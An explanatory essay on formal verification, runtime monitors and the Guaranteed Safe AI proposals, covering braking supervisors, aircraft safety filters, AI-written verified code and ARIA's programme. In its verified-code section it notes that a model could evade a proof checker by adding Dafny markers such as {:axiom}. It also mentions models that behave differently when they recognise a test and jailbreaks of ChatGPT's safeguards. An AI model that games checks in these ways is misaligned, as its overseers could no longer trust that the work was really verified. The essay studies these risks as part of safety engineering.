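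Suppose a network drives a vehicle along a track and a supervisor program can override it with the brakes. A vehicle at speed v that slows down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The supervisor runs every T seconds:

```
if v²/(2a) + margin > clear
then brake
else do what the network asks
```

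The margin is necessary because the network may accelerate until the next check. If the vehicle's greatest acceleration is A, it travels up to vT + AT²/2 in that time, and its braking distance grows as well. Adding the two gives

margin = (1 + A/a)(vT + AT²/2).

If A is 2 and the supervisor runs ten times a second, the margin is 2.8 metres. The supervisor therefore brakes when less than 42.8 metres of track is clear.

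The invariant is that the clear track is never shorter than the braking distance. The proof has two cases, as in the toy train program. If the supervisor lets the network drive, the margin covers the worst the network can do before the next check. If the supervisor brakes, each metre travelled shortens both the clear track and the braking distance by one metre.

The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network could have 300 units or a trillion weights, and developers can retrain it every day without redoing the proof. The supervisor has bounded inputs, an exact property and a few lines of restricted code. Automatic train protection already supervises human drivers in the same way.

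An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter that repeatedly calculates where the aircraft would go if a backup controller took over. The filter changes the main controller's commands when necessary, so that this backup path always reaches a safe state without breaking any limits. In simulations, researchers applied the filter to a neural network that had learned by trial and error to fly the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter.

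*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a safety filter on the real X-62 in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot tried to break the limits. A human pilot gave the commands, although the aircraft can also fly under AI control. The flights are weak statistical evidence, because a filter that failed 19% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing 14 in a row. But they suggest that the mathematical model of the aircraft was accurate enough for the filter to work in flight.

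*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a plan to put a neural network in control of an aircraft. A second monitor behind the filter hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft breaks its limits, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

The proof of the speed supervisor depends on `clear` and a having correct values. If the track is slippery and the brakes achieve only 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. If `clear` comes from a camera and a neural network that misses a person on the track, the supervisor may let the vehicle continue at full speed. A monitor therefore works best when its sensors don't depend on the network it supervises. Trackside train detectors meet that condition on a metro, but they don't detect a person on an open main line.

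The fallback can also be hard to prove correct. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) avoids the need for a proven backup controller by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. If a new plan fails the check, the system keeps following the last one that passed. The researchers tested this on simulated groups of F-16s that used imperfect neural networks to avoid each other. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but with them, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

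*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends monitors as a practical complement to testing and verification where engineers can't verify the whole system. But someone must design the monitor's rule for each use. For an AI agent on a computer, a monitor could block every command that writes outside one folder, because that rule is exact. A rule against sending misleading emails would need a definition of "misleading" that a small program could check.

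### A narrower task

Developers can also restrict what the network has to do. Boeing built an experimental system that uses a neural network and a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) defined a set of runway scenarios in a programming language and generated flight simulator tests from them. The tests revealed conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. Retraining the network with these results eliminated several kinds of failure. Defining the scenarios made it possible to search for failures systematically, but the search didn't prove that none remained.

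*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) approaches the same task differently, modelling only the controller and the aircraft's movement and letting the network's position estimate take any value. The analysis then looks for what the rest of the system needs from the network.

Here is a toy version. Divide the taxiway into five strips numbered −2 to 2 from left to right, with the centre line in strip 0. At each step the controller moves the aircraft one strip right if the estimated position is negative, one strip left if it is positive, and straight ahead if it is zero. There are 25 combinations of true and estimated position, and only four take the aircraft off the taxiway:

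| True position | Estimated position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 or −2 | Leaves on the right |
| −2 | 1 or 2 | Leaves on the left |

So when the aircraft is at one edge of the taxiway, the network must not estimate that it is on the other side of the centre line. This is the only requirement, because a wrong estimate in any other strip can't take the aircraft off the taxiway in one step.

This requirement is an exact property, which neural networks usually lack, and it is much weaker than requiring the network to be right everywhere. But engineers still have to show that the network meets it for every image the camera could produce, and nobody can define that set exactly. Limiting the network to plausible outputs doesn't help, since −2 is a normal estimate and is dangerous only when the aircraft is at the right-hand edge. Testers can still use the requirement to focus on the edges.

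If a network has only a few inputs, developers may be able to replace it with a table, which is easier to check. A table with five inputs and 40 values for each has about 102 million entries. A computer that checks a million entries a second would finish in under two minutes. The ACAS Xu networks replaced such a table to save memory, so a computer with more memory could use the table instead. Engineers would still have to show that the table's advice is safe for inputs that fall between entries. Networks that process camera images have far too many inputs for a table.

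Another option is to work out what a network does and write it as ordinary code. A single line of code could replace the small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers. But people mostly use neural networks for tasks where nobody knows how to write the code. General-purpose models are harder still to restrict, because their value comes from the range of things they can do.

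### Software that arrives with a proof

AI can also write conventional software along with its proof. The finished program contains no neural network, so the methods and rules for ordinary software apply to it.

A simple task in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, is to find a value in a list. A person could specify it as follows:

```
if the result is r ≥ 0:   entry r of the list is x
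if the result is -1:      x is nowhere in the list
```

The AI then supplies both the code and the invariant for its loop:

```
i := 0
while i < length and list[i] ≠ x
    invariant: x is not among the first i entries
    i := i + 1
if i < length then return i else return -1
```

The invariant holds at the start because the first zero entries contain nothing. Each round preserves it, because the program moves past an entry only if that entry isn't x. If the loop reaches the end of the list, the invariant covers every entry, so x is not in the list and −1 is the right answer.

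The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a separate program checks the proof. If the AI suggests a false invariant, the check fails and the AI can try again. This also makes a proof checker useful for training AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the computer scientist David Dalrymple pointed out that a set of tests is easier for a model to cheat than a checker that requires correctness in all cases.

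*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how often language models can write a verified program from a specification alone. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), reports that off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Dafny and Verus, which checks Rust programs, pass their proof obligations to an automatic prover, much as Atelier B does. In Lean, the author has to guide the proof through a series of commands, which may partly explain the lower score. The results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

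Benchmark tasks are small compared with Line 14's 86,000 lines of code, but AI has begun to verify software that people use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a project in which the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

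Proof used to require much more human labour. ARIA gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly five hours per line. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, so a shortage of people who can write proofs is a much weaker obstacle than it was when Matra proved the software of Line 14.

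Cheaper proof helps meet several of the conditions. It lowers both the initial cost and the cost of each release, so proof is more likely to cost less than testing. A project also needs fewer specialists, and its requirements can change more often because the AI can redo the proofs.

But people still have to choose the specification and check that it matches what they intended. If someone forgets the second line of the search specification, a program that always returns −1 will pass. The zlib theorem alone has a similar gap, since a program that copied every file unchanged would also return the original data. A complete specification would also have to require, for example, that the program can read files compressed by other versions of zlib.

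An AI could also get around the checker. In Dafny, the marker `{:axiom}` makes the tool accept a statement without proof, and `{:verify false}` turns off checking for part of a program. Both have legitimate uses, but a model that can't find a proof might add one of them. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about AI-written code that passes verification in this kind of empty way. A weak specification is harder to notice than a forbidden marker, which a script can search for.

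If the AI writes both the specification and the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. RATP had this worry about the proofs of SACEM. Someone who knows what the program is for should read the specification. It also helps to write deliberately wrong programs, such as one that always returns −1, and check whether they fail verification against the specification.

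This approach makes the software that AI writes safer, but it doesn't make the AI itself safe. A model that can write a formally verified railway program can still give someone dangerous advice. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about such proposals, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to build verified tools but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

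Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proof to what an AI system does in the world. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

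The speed supervisor is a very small example. Its world model is the equation for braking distance and the assumption that obstacles don't move towards the vehicle. Its safety specification is that the vehicle never hits anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before releasing it, but users found ways around the safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on a system behaving in use as it did during testing, and it may not if it can recognise a test.

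They add that a specification of outputs isn't enough. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after someone follows it, so a proof about harm needs a model of the consequences.

The paper ranks world models and specifications by how much safety they could provide. The weakest approaches have no explicit world model and rely on people to judge whether the system seems safe. Stronger ones use models of cause and effect that experts have audited, and handwritten specifications for limited properties. The most ambitious would use world models proved consistent with the laws of physics, and a specification that covers everything people might want.

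Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. The set is a safe overestimate, as in abstract interpretation.

Such an overestimate can be too cautious to be useful. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle in the earlier example takes four seconds to stop. If the model allows pedestrians to run in any direction at 3 metres per second, one could cover 12 metres in that time, so the vehicle must slow down whenever anyone is within 12 metres of the path ahead. At 5 metres per second it stops in one second, and the distance falls to 3 metres. The proof would hold on a busy street, but only for a very slow vehicle. Slowing down unnecessarily is the equivalent of a false alarm in Astrée, and to prevent it someone would have to justify a narrower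 model of how pedestrians behave.

The paper also accounts for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this gives 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Guarantees are therefore much easier to obtain for short periods, after which the system must pass another check or shut down.

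### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees about the most serious AI threats won't be available in the near future. His first example is NASA's Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification to look for faults in its landing software, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

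His main objection is that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data on the body's initial state. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes.

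He also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden change. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the computer it runs on.

Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme in this area, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model could correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. She also argues that a guarantee can limit the probability of failure rather than rule it out. If sensor readings no longer match the model, a runtime monitor can switch the system to a backup.

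Her reply works well for machines whose important behaviour can be described by a few measurable quantities, but it is less convincing for people. One critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could construct a sound overestimate of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allowed people to react to a message in any way would be sound, but the verifier would have to reject almost every message.

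Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for safety. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI can cause harm by predicting the results of one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Humans may also be unable to check the AI's own model.

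Some of the disagreement is about what the proposals promise. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked the impossible goal of proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless, when the original proposal was for machines that can't make certain known pathogens. That property can be specified exactly, because a program can compare each order with a list of those pathogens. But it doesn't protect against new ones.

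In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued that engineers don't have to verify whatever systems already exist, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Johnson and Butler said the same about aircraft software. Omohundro wants to use verifiable designs to protect infrastructure, for example by preventing attackers from stealing cryptographic keys.

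Another commenter accepted that engineers could prove a program secure against attack, but not that they could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program could reach.

The most useful distinction in the debate seems to be between using a proof to protect one well-defined system and proving that a general-purpose AI never causes harm. The first proof can rely on a description of that system, but the second would require engineers to describe everything the AI might affect.

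### ARIA changes course

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA planned to show that powerful AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only with such gatekeepers.

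In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the purpose. General-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the money went into tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, and the programme's first practical focus is now cybersecurity.

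Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than most areas of AI safety. An attacker working only over a network can do nothing but send data to a program, so the possible inputs are at least well defined. Engineers can state exact properties, such as that no message ever makes the program write outside its own memory. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme built verified flight control software for vehicles including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break into the software.

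Proof would not stop every attack. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical signals from the hardware, and it estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete, so its plan has teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and they spend the last week learning from the results and choosing the next target.

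ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA doesn't appear to have published results from these projects yet. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
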